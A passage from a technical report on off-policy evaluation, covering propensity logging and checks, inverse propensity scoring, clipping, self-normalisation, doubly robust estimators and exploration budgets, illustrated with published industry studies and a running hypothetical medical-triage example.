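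Randomised data can also lose much of its value when the operator leaves out details of the randomisation. KuaiRand is a public log from a short-video app that sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. Its publishers did not release the probability of a replacement, the position in the list or the video that was replaced. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared random and ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, capped at 1, was 0.13 for random insertions and 0.34 for ordinary recommendations. Without the positions, nobody can tell how much of this gap comes from better matching and how much from where the videos appeared in the list.

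When a system serves a set of items, the propensity of that set is the sum of the probabilities of every way of producing it. Suppose a recommender draws two of three items, one after the other, with starting probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. It draws A and then B with probability 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30, and B and then A with probability 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.21. If the order makes no difference to the user, the propensity of the pair is 0.51, and an estimate based on only the first figure would give the pair far too much weight. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact total without listing every order, provided that each draw depends only on which items the system has already chosen.

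### Checking the logged probabilities

Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) randomised Bing's spelling corrections, and in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* they describe verifying the propensities (the logged probabilities) as one of the most critical steps. Engineers can replay each draw from its stored seed and check that it gives the same action. They can also compare how often an action occurs with the sum of its logged probabilities. If each of the 80,000 low-risk triage patients had a logged referral probability of 0.05, the expected number of referrals would be 4,000, with a standard deviation of 62, so a log with 4,400 referrals would indicate a fault. A related test takes a single action with logged probability *p* and scores each case 1/*p* if the system took the action and 1/(1 − *p*) if it did not. The average score over all cases should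 be about 2. Tests of this kind exposed faults in earlier versions of the Bing data.

Both frequency tests assume a fixed list of actions. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) proposes a more general test for advertising logs, where the eligible ads vary from page to page. It uses the *importance weight*, which is an action's probability under the policy being evaluated divided by its propensity. If the propensities are right, the weights should average 1 for any new policy that overlaps with the old one. In the nurse example, the weights for a policy of referring everyone average 1.5 among high-risk patients, which reveals the error.

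A log can pass all the frequency tests and still be misleading. Suppose the nurse moves 500 very sick patients from home advice to referral and 500 healthier ones the other way, and the log pairs each served action with the probability that the assistant gave it. The totals are as expected, but the patients given home advice are healthier than they would be under random assignment. Replaying the draws would reveal the swaps. Another safeguard is to run a second policy live and compare its results with an estimate from the randomised logs. Li and colleagues did this for a week, with about 15 million randomised search pages, and the daily estimates closely matched the second policy's actual results.

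### Choosing a design

With a separate randomised slice, a small share of cases goes to a policy built for learning and the rest stay with the ordinary system. Wang and colleagues note that this limits the randomness most users experience. It also keeps logging simple, though only the slice supplies randomised data. Shuffling a whole list of recommendations can make a product much worse, so *ACT* (2025), a paper on tuning recommenders, places two random candidates in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests.

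The operator can give some actions a higher chance than others within the slice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that equal chances minimise the worst-case error when the operator knows nothing about the outcomes or the policies to be evaluated. With some knowledge, the operator can get a much more accurate estimate. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 cases concentrated on ten promising recommendations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 cases spread evenly. The policy under evaluation also favoured the best ten, so this is close to an ideal case.

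For a known policy, that paper's formula gives the most precise estimate by making each action's probability proportional to the policy's own probability times the square root of how often the outcome follows that action. This favours actions that users like when the outcome is a purchase or a play, but it favours the dangerous action when the outcome is hospitalisation. To evaluate a policy that splits triage patients evenly between home advice and referral, an operator following the formula would send 55% of them home. Operators should not follow it without a limit on the harm.

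Another design gives every permitted action a small probability across all traffic. With probability *ε*, the system chooses uniformly among *K* permitted actions, and otherwise it takes its usual one. Each alternative then has a propensity of *ε*/*K*, and the usual action has 1 − *ε* + *ε*/*K*. With two actions, an *ε* of 10% gives the triage assistant's propensities of 0.05 and 0.95 for low-risk patients, and 20% gives its 0.10 and 0.90 for high-risk patients. MSN used an *ε* of 33%, but its editors had already approved every article. Bing's more cautious spelling study always kept the top suggestion and included each of the others with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, higher for those with better scores. Most users therefore still got sensible results, but the data cannot show what would happen without the top suggestion.

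Adding random noise to a score or threshold changes decisions only in borderline cases. Suppose a triage app refers patients whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, and the operator draws the threshold uniformly between 8% and 12% for each patient. A patient at 9% now has a 25% chance of referral and one at 11% has a 75% chance, while the advice for patients at 5% or 20% never changes. The operator can use the data to judge whether to move the threshold a little, but not to estimate what would happen if the app referred everyone.

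A system can also randomise the settings of its ranking formula. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest ranks about 2,000 candidate items per request by a weighted sum of predictions. To collect data, Pinterest draws two of the weights at random from seven values each, which gives 49 combinations, each with a propensity of 1/49. Users still see a sensible ranking, and the recorded propensities remain valid if the steps after the ranking would work the same way under the policy being evaluated. Pinterest can use the data to evaluate any rule for choosing among the 49 combinations, but the data are much less useful for evaluating a new ranking model.

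The triage estimand compares the assistant with referral for everyone, so the operator needs some referrals among every kind of patient. If the assistant were deterministic, the operator would only need to refer a random few of the low-risk patients whom the assistant would otherwise send home. This exploration uses up appointments but exposes nobody to extra home advice. The number of patients to include depends on the exploration budget.

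### Netflix's exploration slice

Netflix serves a small fraction of its traffic with artwork drawn at random from each title's candidates, and logs the exact probability of choosing each image when it is shown. Kong and colleagues consider exact logging the most important factor in making estimates from past data track live results. They used this traffic to evaluate changes to a system with a separate model for each of five artwork formats. One variant added information about the images' content, another replaced the five models with a single one, and a third did both.

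| | Image content only | Single model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard, estimated | −0.32% | −0.02% | +0.04% |
| Vertical box, estimated | −0.13% | −0.30% | −0.09% |
| Short panel, estimated | +1.07% | +2.24% | +5.69% |
| Horizontal panel, estimated | −0.03% | +0.25% | +1.09% |
| Landscape panel, estimated | +0.42% | +1.65% | +1.67% |
| All formats, live test | −0.03% | +0.02% | +0.127% |

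The estimates are changes in rewards such as plays, relative to the old models. The live tests ran for at least four weeks and measured how well members discovered things to watch. Only the combined variant produced a statistically significant gain (*p* < 0.005). It had also looked strongest in the logs from the randomised slice.

The sizes of the estimated gains were less reliable. The single model had estimated gains above 1.6% on two formats, but no detectable effect in the live test. This may be partly because the estimates treat each format separately, while members see several formats in one session and the live metric covers them all. The published estimates also have no confidence intervals. An operator who used such a slice to measure harm could reasonably use it to decide which versions to test live, but should not expect the live test to show the same percentage.

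### Bing's random ad reserves

Bottou and colleagues randomised a number that users never see. Bing places an ad in the main column only if its score exceeds a minimum called a reserve. For each results page in the experiment, the system drew a number *z* from a standard normal distribution and multiplied all the main-column reserves by

*m* = *ρ* exp(−*σ*²/2 + *σz*), with *ρ* = 1 and *σ* = 0.3.

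The multipliers follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1, and 95% of them lie between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of lowering the reserves, they gave more weight to pages that drew low multipliers. For an 18% cut with the same amount of noise, a page with a multiplier of 0.8 has a weight of 1.19, and a page with a multiplier of 1.2 has a weight of 0.49.

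A second, equally large group of pages ran at the same time with reserves about 18% lower, which provided a check on the estimates. Its ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched them. Compared with a third group that ran without randomisation, the noise caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of main-column ads. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant.

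The uncertainty grew sharply for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored. Bottou and colleagues extended the usable range by computing weights from the ads shown instead of the multiplier drawn. Users respond to the ads on the page, so all multipliers that produce the same page are equivalent for estimating clicks. The new weight is the page's total probability under the proposed reserves divided by its total probability under the original ones. Computing it requires knowing every step between the draw and the page, which is the information Malmir and colleagues found missing.

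The experiment could not measure slow effects. It assigned each page at random without regard to the user, so one person could see pages from several groups. If seeing more ads gradually led people to ignore them, the effect would have spread across all the groups.

### Detecting whether a prediction changes what it predicts

Small random changes can also show whether a model influences its own future predictions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding a little noise to each prediction before other systems use it, then checking whether the model's next prediction for the same case depends on that noise. The noise is independent of everything else, so it can affect the next prediction only if the noisy prediction changed something the model later takes as input.

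In the simplest version, raising today's prediction by one unit raises the next one by *β* units. The estimate of *β* is the covariance between the noise and the next prediction, divided by the variance of the noise. Analysts can make the estimate more precise by first subtracting the part of the next prediction that they would expect from today's. If what remains has a standard deviation of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added to 50,000 cases gives a standard error of 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × √50,000), or about 0.022, which is small enough to detect a *β* of 0.1.

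A positive *β* suggests a self-reinforcing loop, as when a search engine makes pages popular by promoting those it predicts will be popular. A negative *β* could mean that a high risk score led to treatment that lowered the patient's later risk. The sign of *β* is not enough to determine whether people are better off. The test also cannot detect effects that never reach the model's inputs, such as a death at home that the app does not record.

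Wager and colleagues tested the method on a model in use at a search engine, but they simulated the feedback by altering historical logs according to half a dozen rules. These rules violated the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The method still recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including a suspected jump whose location the researchers had specified in advance.

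## Estimating harm by reweighting the logs

An operator who recorded the probability of each action can use old logs to estimate how much harm a different policy would have caused. The standard method, *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), multiplies each logged outcome by its importance weight and averages the results, so patients who received rare advice count for more.

Let *y* be 1 if a patient went to hospital within 30 days and 0 otherwise, *p* the propensity of the advice the patient received, and *π* the probability of that same advice under the new policy. The weight is *w* = *π*/*p*, and for *n* patients

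IPS estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢyᵢ*.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs collected in the same way equals the true rate. To see why, take patients with the same recorded information, and let *μ*(*a*) be their probability of harm after action *a*. The deployed policy takes *a* with probability *p*(*a*), so the average of *wy* among these patients is

Σ *p*(*a*) × [*π*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)] × *μ*(*a*) = Σ *π*(*a*) *μ*(*a*),

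summed over the actions, which is their harm rate under the new policy. The propensities cancel whatever the values of *μ*, so the analyst needs no theory of why patients fall ill. They cancel only if the logged figure is the probability the system really used. Overlap must also hold, because an action that the deployed policy never takes drops out of the sum. And *μ* has to stay the same under the new policy, which would not be true if referring everyone made patients wait longer for a doctor.

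| Logged cases | Hospitalisations | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, home advice | 1,140 | 1/0.95 = 1.05 | 1,200 |
| High risk, home advice | 240 | 1/0.10 = 10 | 2,400 |
| Low risk, referral | 40 | 1/0.05 = 20 | 800 |
| High risk, referral | 1,440 | 1/0.90 = 1.11 | 1,600 |

The two home-advice rows add up to 3,600 hospitalisations per 100,000 patients, or 3.6%, and the two referral rows add up to 2,400, or 2.4%. These are the correct rates, whereas the raw comparison gave 1.77% for home advice and 6.73% for referral.

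### How precise the estimates are

A real log would scatter around these figures, and the scatter depends on the weights. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, divide the variance of IPS into three parts. With correct propensities and a new policy that always takes one action in each case, their formula becomes

*n* × variance = E[*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*p*] + Var[*μ*] + E[*μ*²(1 − *p*)/*p*],

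where E is an average over patients, and *μ* and *p* refer to the action the new policy would take. The term E[*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*p*] is outcome noise: among patients with a 12% risk, chance decides which ones go to hospital. Var[*μ*] reflects differences in risk between patients, and E[*μ*²(1 − *p*)/*p*] reflects chance in who happened to receive the advice.

When everyone gets home advice, the three parts are 0.2236, 0.0018 and 0.0259. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Nearly nine tenths of the variance is outcome noise, and most of that comes from the 2,000 high-risk patients with a weight of 10. The standard error is 0.13 points for referral and 0.21 points for the difference between the two policies. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 to 1.6 points. The operator can be confident that home advice does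 harm, but less certain how much, since the upper end is twice the lower end.

If the assistant had tossed a fair coin for every patient, the standard error would have been 0.11. With the assistant's actual propensities, the estimate would need about 360,000 patients to match that precision.

Analysts often summarise the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

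effective sample size = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*².

The effective sample size is about 35,200 for the 78,000 home-advice cases and about 6,200 for the 22,000 referral cases. These figures are only a rough guide, and they can overstate the precision of a harm estimate. An ordinary sample of 35,200 patients with a 3.6% hospitalisation rate would have a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, but the true standard error of the home-advice estimate is 0.16 points. The formula uses only the weights, so it does not account for the fact that the largest weights in this estimate belong to the sickest patients, who contribute most of the outcome noise.

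When the estimand is a difference between two policies, the analyst can weight the difference directly. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, use the average of [(*π*₁ − *π*₂)/*p*] × *y*, where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two policies' probabilities for the logged action. An action that both policies take equally often gets a weight of zero and adds no noise. Applied to the comparisons from earlier in the report, the triage logs give these results:

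| Comparison | Change in hospitalisations per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Home advice for all or referral for all | +1,200 | 207 |
| Deployed policy or referral for all | +460 | 126 |
| Deployed version or previous version | +40 | 8 |
| Deployed policy or nurses without AI | −20 | 25 |

The sample estimand of 460 has a 95% interval from about 210 to 710. The comparison of the two versions is far more precise because both versions treat low-risk patients identically, so only high-risk patients contribute, with weights of at most one half. The same weighting can make a live A/B test more precise. We cannot determine from the logs whether the assistant is safer than the nurses, even if we know the nurses' probabilities exactly.

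### Clipping, and the inner and outer intervals

A few cases with very large weights can dominate an estimate, so many analysts *clip* the weights, replacing *w* with the smaller of *w* and a limit *R*. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but biases it. The bias in a single harm rate is always downward, because lowering a weight can only remove harm from the total, but the bias in a difference between two policies can go in either direction.

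| Largest weight allowed | Home advice for all | Referral for all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no clipping) | 3.60% | 2.40% | +1.20 points |
| 10 | 3.60% | 2.00% | +1.60 points |
| 5 | 2.40% | 1.80% | +0.60 points |
| 2 | 1.68% | 1.68% | 0 |

A limit of 5 cuts the standard error of the home-advice rate from 0.16 to 0.08 points but lowers the estimate by 1.2 points. With a limit of 2, the comparison shows no harm.

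Bottou and colleagues clip in a different way that keeps track of what is lost. They set every weight of *R* or more to zero, then calculate how much the discarded cases could have mattered. The weights should average 1, so if the remaining ones average *W*, the missing 1 − *W* is the share of the new policy's decisions that the log barely covers. If the outcome always lies between 0 and *M*, the true rate must lie between the clipped rate and the clipped rate plus *M*(1 − *W*). Bottou and colleagues call this range the *inner interval*. The *outer interval* is the ordinary sampling error around the clipped rate. Together they give

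clipped estimate − *ε* ≤ true rate ≤ clipped estimate + *M*(1 − *W* + *ξ*) + *ε*,

where *ε* and *ξ* allow for sampling error in the clipped estimate and in *W*.

The two intervals have to be narrowed in different ways. Suppose the triage analyst sets *R* at 5 and so discards every high-risk patient who received home advice. The clipped estimate is 1.2%, with an outer interval of only ±0.07 points. *W* is 0.8 and *M* is 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, so the inner interval runs from 1.2% to 21.2%, the same range as for an assistant that never gives high-risk patients home advice. More data of the same kind would not narrow the inner interval, so the operator would have to randomise more among high-risk patients or justify a smaller *M*. If doctors were sure that no more than 30% of these patients would go to hospital, *M* would be 0.3 and the upper end would fall to 7.2%.

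If the analyst clips nothing but has only 5,000 patients, the inner interval has no width and the outer one is about 3.6% ± 1.4 percentage points. The operator can narrow the outer interval by collecting more data in the same way.

In the Bing study of ad reserves, the inner interval widened sharply outside the range the random multipliers had explored. The researchers narrowed it a little by giving a weight of 1 to every page with no eligible ads, because such a page would have had no clicks at any reserve. They set *R* at the fifth-largest weight, which gave consistent results, though in theory *R* should be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Their intervals remain valid even without the overlap that plain IPS requires.

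### Self-normalisation and additive baselines

The weights average exactly 1 only in expectation, and a particular log usually has slightly too much or too little total weight. The *self-normalised* estimator corrects for this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

self-normalised estimate = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

The self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the outcomes, whereas IPS can give impossible values in small samples. In a log of five patients, if the only one hospitalised has a weight of 10, the IPS estimate of the hospitalisation rate is 200%. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, point out another advantage: adding a constant to every outcome shifts the self-normalised estimate by exactly that constant, which is not true of IPS. As a result, self-normalised estimates of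 the share harmed and the share unharmed always add up to 100%.

Self-normalisation has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. Bottou and colleagues warn that it fails badly when part of the population is missing. If an assistant never sends high-risk patients home, self-normalisation would raise the IPS estimate for sending every patient home only from 1.2% to 1.5%, which is the low-risk patients' rate applied to everyone.

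An *additive control variate* instead subtracts a constant baseline *β* from every outcome before weighting, then adds it back:

additive estimate = *β* + (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *β*).

This equals the IPS estimate minus *β* times the amount by which the average weight exceeds 1. It is unbiased for any *β* fixed in advance, and its variance is lowest when *β* is the covariance of *w* and *wy* divided by the variance of *w*.

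Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the best additive baseline is at least as accurate as self-normalisation, and strictly more accurate in most cases. They show that the self-normalised estimator behaves like an additive one whose baseline is the new policy's true harm rate. The difference between these two estimators shrinks so quickly with *n* that it soon stops mattering, and the policy's own harm rate is rarely the best baseline. Using it instead of the best *β* adds

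(1/*n*) × [*V* × Var(*w*) − Cov(*w*, *wy*)]² / Var(*w*)

to the variance, where *V* is that harm rate.

Suppose that in the triage example, 2,050 high-risk patients received home advice by chance instead of 2,000, and 12% of them went to hospital as expected. The average weight is now 1.005 and the IPS estimate is 3.66%. Self-normalisation lowers the estimate only to 3.64%, because it removes the surplus weight as though it belonged to average patients, with a 3.6% risk, when it belongs to high-risk patients. The best *β* is 11.8%, close to the high-risk patients' rate of 12%, and it brings the estimate back to 3.60%.

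Over many logs, the standard error for universal home advice is 0.159 points with IPS, 0.154 with self-normalisation and 0.150 with the best baseline. Switching from self-normalisation to the best baseline reduces the standard error about as much as adding 5% more patients. Jeunen and Gupta expect larger gains when the two policies differ a lot and negligible ones when they are similar, and they still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. The best *β* has to be estimated from data, and using the same log introduces a bias that shrinks as fast as that of self-normalisation. An analyst can remove this bias by estimating *β* on one part of the log and applying it to the rest.

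Neither correction fixes wrong propensities. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that, like self-normalisation, keeps weights bounded. The paper reports that this estimator does better than self-normalisation, particularly when the propensities are wrong.

### Outcome models and doubly robust estimation

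An analyst can also avoid weights entirely by training a model *m*(*x*, *a*) that predicts harm from the patient's information *x* and the action *a*, then averaging its predictions under the new policy:

outcome-model estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₐ *π*(*a* | *xᵢ*) *m*(*xᵢ*, *a*).

The model's estimate usually has low variance because it involves no division by small propensities, but it can be biased. The model is fitted mostly to cases that the deployed policy favoured, which may not be the ones that matter under the new policy, and a narrow interval around the estimate does not account for the model's mistakes. Suppose the triage analyst fits a linear model that assumes home advice adds the same risk for everyone. The true added risk is 0.5 points for low-risk patients and 4 points for high-risk ones, but the model gives a single figure of 1.6 points. That is a third above the true average of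 1.2, and more data would not change it.

A *doubly robust estimator* adds a weighted correction to the model's prediction:

doubly robust estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ { Σₐ *π*(*a* | *xᵢ*) *m*(*xᵢ*, *a*) + *wᵢ*[*yᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*)] }.

If the model is right, the corrections average out to zero. If the model is wrong but the propensities are right, the corrections remove its bias, so the linear model's 1.6 points would return to 1.2 on average. Dudík, Langford and Li show that when both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. Suppose that for high-risk patients who received home advice, the model predicts a 10% risk instead of 12%, and the logged propensity is 0.08 instead of 0.10. The model alone is 2 points too low, and IPS, at 15%, is 3 points too high. The doubly robust estimate is 10% + (12% − 10%) × 0.10/0.08 = 12.5%, which is half a point too high.

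The guarantee holds only if the model is fixed independently of the cases being evaluated. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) suggests splitting the log, fitting the model on one part and evaluating on the other. The model need not be purely statistical. Bottou and colleagues, who use the same correction, suggest rerunning Bing's ad auction under the new settings and simulating the clicks.

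Dudík, Langford and Li tested the method on nine public classification data sets. For each example, they revealed whether one randomly chosen label was correct, then used these partial answers to estimate a classifier's overall error rate. They repeated this 500 times. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors. The outcome model alone gave estimates far from the true error rate. The test favoured both weighted methods because the experimenters had set the propensities themselves.

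### Why a perfect outcome model barely helps with rare harm

The benefit of an outcome model depends on how common the outcome is. Gupta and Maji give the variance left in a yes-or-no outcome after subtracting the model's prediction *m*, including any error in the prediction, as

*μ*(1 − *μ*) + (*μ* − *m*)².

Without a model, *m* is zero and the total is *μ*. With a perfect model, *m* equals *μ* and the total falls to *μ*(1 − *μ*), a reduction by a fraction *μ*. If 90% of viewers finish a film, a perfect model removes 90% of this variance. Among triage patients who receive home advice, it removes 1.5% for those at low risk and 12% for those at high risk. Most of the variance remains for these patients because knowing a patient's risk does not reveal whether that patient will go to hospital.

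For the difference between home advice and referral, the standard error falls only from 0.21 to 0.20 points, about the same reduction as adding 8% more patients. For the home-advice rate alone, a perfect model barely improves on the constant 11.8%. No other estimator can get the standard error of the difference much below 0.20 points without further assumptions about the outcomes, because almost all the remaining variance is outcome noise. The operator needs more patients, or more randomisation where the weights are largest.

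Imperfect models can make the estimates worse. Gupta and colleagues note that doubly robust estimation does not always reduce the variance and that plain IPS sometimes does better. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, found an extreme case at a payments company whose recommender adjusts transactions to make banks more likely to approve them. Egg compared estimates from past logs with the results of live A/B tests over a year. The IPS and self-normalised estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the live results every week. The outcome model's estimates had a negative correlation, and the doubly robust estimates had a correlation close to zero.

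Egg suspects the outcome model is the cause, but that may not be the full explanation, because when the propensities are correct, a poor outcome model adds noise to a doubly robust estimate but no bias. Whatever the cause, an operator should report the IPS estimate beside the doubly robust one and investigate if they disagree.

Two features of Egg's setting do not carry over to estimating harm. Most of the variance disappeared after about a million transactions, but a harm a hundred times rarer than the outcome Egg measured would need about a hundred times as many cases for the same relative precision, given similar weights. Egg also uses the estimates to choose which variants to test live, and worries more about rejecting a good variant than passing a bad one, because the live test will catch it. When the outcome is harm, the live test exposes people to the bad variant before catching it.

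Combining several estimators can narrow the interval. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) weights different estimates of the same quantity by their variances and covariances, so that the combination has the smallest possible variance. On one campaign in a fashion retailer's public log, the combined interval was 47% as wide as that of the best single estimator, equivalent to having about four times as much data. The improvement was smaller for the retailer's other campaigns. In simulations with about a million cases, the combination moved away from the truth when it included a biased outcome model with a misleadingly narrow interval. Combining estimators would help little on the triage logs, because the same outcome noise affects all of them.

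### Very many actions

Weights grow with the number of possible actions. If the deployed policy chooses at random among 1,000 items and the new policy always shows a particular item, the weight is 1,000 whenever that item appears. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) increased the number of actions in a simulation from 10 to 5,000 while keeping the number of cases fixed. The variance and mean squared error of IPS rose more than 300-fold. Doubly robust estimation was somewhat less affected but also degraded badly.

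Their remedy is to weight by features of the action, such as a film's genre, instead of by the action itself:

feature-weighted estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [*π*(*eᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *p*(*eᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] *yᵢ*,

where *e* is the feature, and *π* and *p* are now the probabilities that the new and deployed policies show an item with that feature. In their small example, the deployed policy never takes action A and takes B and C with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The new policy takes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Ordinary weighting gives B a weight of 4 and cannot handle A at all. Each action can have any of three features, with different probabilities, and the weights for the features are 1.5, 0.56 and 1.2. All three features occur in the log, so the estimator can use them even though A never does.

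The method needs overlap only for the features, but it also requires that actions affect the outcome only through those features. This second requirement matters for estimating harm because the features may leave out what makes an action harmful. Suppose a health app chooses at random among 1,000 advice texts, 250 for each of four kinds of advice, and the operator wants to know what would happen if it always sent one particular text. In a log of 100,000 patients, about 100 received that text. Weighting by the kind of advice uses 25,000 patients, each with a weight of only 4. But if the text omits a warning about breathlessness and harms 5% of patients, while the others harm 1%, the feature-weighted estimate is about 1.02%, because it averages the text with the 249 others of the same kind.

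Adding features reduces this bias but brings back the variance, because with features detailed enough to identify each action, the estimator becomes ordinary IPS. Saito and Joachims recommend sometimes dropping features, because accepting a little bias can reduce the overall error. That may suit a comparison of click rates, but an operator looking for a rare hazard should keep any feature that could plausibly cause it.

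The right features for describing an action can also depend on the case. *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Chandak, Liu and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a dose of adrenaline that saves one patient and kills another. A fixed description of the dose treats the two cases alike. The paper's method learns features of the case and the action together, and trains them to balance bias against variance. It had lower errors than an earlier method of learning features, in simulations and on a fashion retailer's data.

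### Checking the weights

Before trusting an estimate, an analyst can check that the average weight is close to 1. For universal home advice in the triage logs, the average has a standard error of only 0.004, so a value of 0.97 would be a clear warning. The analyst can also check the largest weights, because the result may depend on very few patients. Forty low-risk patients who went to hospital after a referral, each with a weight of 20, account for a third of the 2.4% estimate for universal referral. If there had been 50 of them, the estimate would have been 2.6%. Reporting the number of harm events behind an estimate, as well as the number of cases, is therefore useful.

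The analyst should also repeat the calculation with several clipping limits. If the result changes as much as the triage difference did, from 1.2 points to 1.6 and then to zero, it depends on a few heavily weighted cases. The unclipped estimate may still be correct, as it is in this example.

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* shows that weighting can go badly wrong even when the propensities are known exactly. The paper presents a public log of 103 million banner ads from the advertising company Criteo. Criteo's system filled each banner with one to six products, drawn at random with unequal probabilities from a pool up to about ten times as large. The paper estimates what would have happened if the system had drawn them with equal probabilities.

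| Products in banner | Average of 1/propensity | Largest 1/propensity | Average weight (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 536,000 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 2 | 329 | 338 million | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| 3 | 18,700 | 32 billion | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 9.8 trillion | 0.88 ± 0.39 |
| 5 | 26 million | 2 trillion | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.5 billion | 2,340 trillion | 0.51 ± 0.07 |

With correct propensities the weights should always average 1, but with five products they averaged 0.37. Much of the missing weight probably belongs to banners so unlikely that none of them appeared in the log. Just one such banner would have raised the average sharply. The usual intervals are calculated from the spread of the weights that did appear, so they are too narrow, and five of the six exclude the correct value.

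The estimates for five-product banners were correspondingly poor. The real system received 126 clicks per 10,000 banners. For random selection, IPS estimated 59 ± 49 and self-normalisation estimated 157. The second estimate would mean that picking products at random got about a quarter more clicks than Criteo's own system. If the outcome had been a harm, IPS would probably have missed more than half of it because the average weight was low.

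The researchers restricted their main tests to banners with one product, where the method was usable. On a third of that data, they estimated that random selection would have produced 44.7 ± 2.1 clicks per 10,000, compared with 53.5 for the real system.

All these checks can pass even when the propensities are wrong because they omit a confounder. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, consider analysts who have no recorded propensities and estimate them from how often each action occurs. They prove that the weights still average 1 for any new policy, however strong the confounding. In the triage logs, such an analyst would see home advice in 78% of cases and give each of those patients a weight of 1/0.78, or 1.28. The average weight is exactly 1 and no weight is large, but the estimates are 1.77% for home advice and 6.73% for referral,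 which are the same misleading figures the raw comparison gave.

In a simulation with two million cases, Jeunen and London found that this approach picked the worse of two actions unless the logging policy chose almost at random. So a good average weight is reassuring only when the propensities come from the system's own random draw.

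## Setting the exploration budget

An *exploration budget* is the traffic, lost quality and added harm that an operator accepts in order to learn. To set one, the operator chooses the smallest effect worth detecting, calculates how many cases that takes, and works out how much harm exploration will do over those cases.

### From precision to traffic and harm

Suppose the triage assistant has become deterministic again, giving home advice to all low-risk patients and referring all high-risk ones. To compare home advice for all with referral for all, the operator gives the other action a small probability *ε* in each group. A study has 80% *power* if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance level, the effect must then be 2.8 times the standard error, so the number of cases needed is

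*n* = 7.85 × *V* / Δ²,

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared (before rounding), Δ is the effect and *V* is the variance of a single case's contribution to the estimate. With IPS, *V* is the average over patients of *μ*/*p* for home advice plus *μ*/*p* for referral, minus Δ². At an *ε* of 1%, *V* is 3.23, and three quarters of it comes from home advice for high-risk patients, where 12% is divided by 0.01. Detecting the effect of 1.2 percentage points then takes about 176,000 cases.

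| Probability of the other action | Cases needed | High-risk patients sent home | Extra hospitalisations | Low-risk patients referred | Hospitalisations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,746,000 | 349 | 14.0 | 1,397 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 176,000 | 352 | 14.1 | 1,408 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 36,500 | 365 | 14.6 | 1,459 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 19,100 | 383 | 15.3 | 1,530 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 6,500 | 653 | 26.1 | 2,613 | 13.1 |

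The precision depends mostly on how many patients get the unusual advice, and the study needs about 1,750 of them. At any low rate, exploration therefore causes about 14 extra hospitalisations among high-risk patients and avoids about 7 among low-risk ones, and a higher rate mainly shortens the study. This no longer holds well above 10%, where the group that gets the usual advice is small enough for its outcomes to add appreciable noise.

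The two directions of exploration don't need the same rate. If the operator refers 5% of low-risk patients but sends home only 1% of high-risk ones, the study takes 141,000 cases, causes 11 extra hospitalisations and avoids 28. It also uses about 5,400 more appointments than the assistant would have used by itself.

If the operator only needs to decide whether to replace the assistant with blanket referral, it can avoid harmful exploration by randomising only low-risk patients. The effect to detect is then only 0.4 percentage points, so the study needs 398,000 cases at a 1% exploration rate or 85,000 at 5%. Either way, exploration adds a little over 3,000 appointments and prevents about 16 hospitalisations.

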